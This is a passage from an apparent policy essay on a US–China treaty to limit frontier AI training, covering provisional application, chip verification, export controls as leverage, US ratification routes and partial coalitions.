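If the treaty named both countries, a simultaneous deposit would add little legal protection. It would still help politically, as it did for the two presidents who joined the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou. If any two or twenty states could bring the treaty into force, a joint deposit would be essential. In either case, both governments would have to complete domestic approval and hold their finished instruments until the deposit, so the date would depend on the slower legislature. Approval need not take three years, but a joint ceremony would not speed it up.

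Countries could apply some of the treaty's terms provisionally before it enters into force. Exchanging information and registering chips would be the most suitable terms, since neither requires a country to give up any of its lead. A provisional halt to large training runs would be riskier. If the United States observed the halt for six months while China secretly did not, the United States could lose roughly the whole lead that Scher and colleagues attribute to it.

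Either side could reduce this loss if it could suspend the halt on, say, thirty days' notice. Under the ordinary rule of the Vienna Convention, a side would first have to declare that it did not intend to join the treaty, so the text should allow suspension without such a declaration. Frequent inspections would also be necessary, because the right to suspend is useful to a government only if it knows that its rival is cheating.

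### Finding the chips before ratification

Inspectors would be more useful from the first day if governments had already located most of the chips. The test ban's monitoring network similarly began operating without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Scher and colleagues recommend that states use their intelligence services to find chips before the agreement starts. Satellites can detect data centres with more than 10,000 H100 equivalents by their electrical substations and the heat they give off, but smaller ones are much easier to hide.

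Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. The difference would fill about 130 data centres of 10,000 chips each. An American senator could reasonably ask for a better count before voting to limit American companies. Chinese officials would want the same assurance about secret American facilities. Each side would also worry that inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

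Even modest preparations have been slow. In September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. It was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two sides also planned to discuss sharing methods for testing advanced systems. Testing methods are a good place to begin because inspectors would need them and neither country would have to slow its AI development to share them.

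Early verification could hurt the treaty's supporters by revealing that one country was further ahead than its rival had thought. This might make the leader less willing to stop and the follower more anxious to catch up. On balance the information should still help, because a treaty that both sides ratified under a mistaken belief would be unlikely to last.

### Chips as a penalty and as a reward

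Trade restrictions worked for the Montreal Protocol because its members made up most of the market. A treaty on AI could have a similar advantage, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, supply most of the memory that these chips use. If these companies' home countries denied chips and equipment to a country outside the treaty, that country could hardly train a frontier system once its existing chips had worn out or become obsolete.

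The United States has already used much of this threat against China, though. It restricts sales of its most advanced chips, and on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule against renting large numbers of them to Chinese companies abroad. ChinaTalk puts the limit at roughly 760 H100s for each foreign data centre, beyond which the supplier needs a licence. Since China already faces most of the penalty, it has less reason to join to avoid it.

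The restrictions could instead give the American government something to offer. It could relax them for chips that China placed under inspection, as part of the exchange in which both countries ratified. This would be valuable to China while its own production is low. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The offer would lose value as Chinese production improved. KJZZ reported a related point from Trump, who said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

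Neither the penalty nor the reward would put much pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Trade restrictions could bring in third countries and perhaps China, but they could not replace an American decision to join.

### How the United States would approve the treaty

Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Thirty-four senators can therefore block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention passed with seven votes to spare. The test ban treaty received 48 votes in 1999, so it would also have failed under a simple majority rule.

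Presidents conclude most international agreements by other means. Both houses of Congress approve a congressional-executive agreement by majority vote, although opponents in the Senate can usually delay the vote unless 60 senators agree to end debate. Congress approved an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles this way in 1972. A sole executive agreement relies on powers the president already has and needs no vote.

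A sole executive agreement would be the fastest option and could take effect on the day of signature. It would suit an incident channel or an exchange of test methods. It is much less suitable for a limit on training, because the president would probably need a new law to forbid private companies from training large models. An arms control statute also requires a treaty or legislation for militarily significant limits on American armaments, though lawyers could argue about whether a frontier AI system counts as an armament.

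Congress would have to pass a law either way, so a congressional-executive agreement has a practical advantage over a treaty. A single act could approve the agreement, impose the limit on companies, set an expiry date and authorise the president to deposit the instrument as soon as China was ready to deposit its own. With a treaty, the Senate might consent but the House of Representatives might then refuse to pass the law needed to carry it out.

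The argument for a Senate vote is that 67 votes would show broad support across parties, which China might value more than speed. The United States has joined and left the Paris Agreement twice, each time without a Senate vote. But the Senate's consent would not guarantee that the country stayed in a treaty. In 2002, President George W. Bush withdrew from a missile defence treaty that the Senate had approved thirty years earlier. A limit written into American law would be harder to abandon, because a president cannot repeal a law alone.

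### Starting with only some of the states

If the two leading countries are not ready at the same time, other governments have to decide whether to wait for them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a treaty can work without every country if its members control the supply of advanced chips and know how their own chips are used. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring at first, which would make joining later cheaper for smaller countries. Members could use shared computing centres for harmless purposes, and could ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. The team also warns that every year of delay makes unauthorised projects harder to prevent.

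It takes seriously the objection that a partial coalition would slow down the most careful countries while the least careful continued, so the first dangerous system might come from a worse developer than it would have otherwise. Researchers could move abroad, and even a small number might matter because few people can advance frontier AI. Companies outside the coalition could sell cheaper services because they would not have to pay for inspections. If one country then rushed to build superintelligence and the members doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the limits and join the race.

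How serious these problems are depends on which countries have not joined. In the team's proposal, both the United States and China join early. Scher and colleagues expect that a developer elsewhere would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up with a coalition of the two, and restrictions on chips could lengthen that. This would be enough time to recruit other countries, but governments would lose it if they waited for everyone to join before starting. The case for starting without full participation is therefore strong when both leading countries have joined.

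It is much weaker for a coalition of the United States and its allies. The United States would have to stop while China continued, for an estimated benefit of about six months. China might also see the coalition as an attempt to hold it back. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. The declaration concerns the security of technology and infrastructure. A similar group that also claimed to set limits for the world would probably meet stronger objections.

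A coalition without the United States would have at most 28 per cent of the world's computing power, so it could not hold back frontier AI development by limiting only its own. It could still agree on how to register chips and try out inspections in its own data centres. Its members would give up little by doing so, and the United States and China would have a tested system to join if they later decided to limit training.
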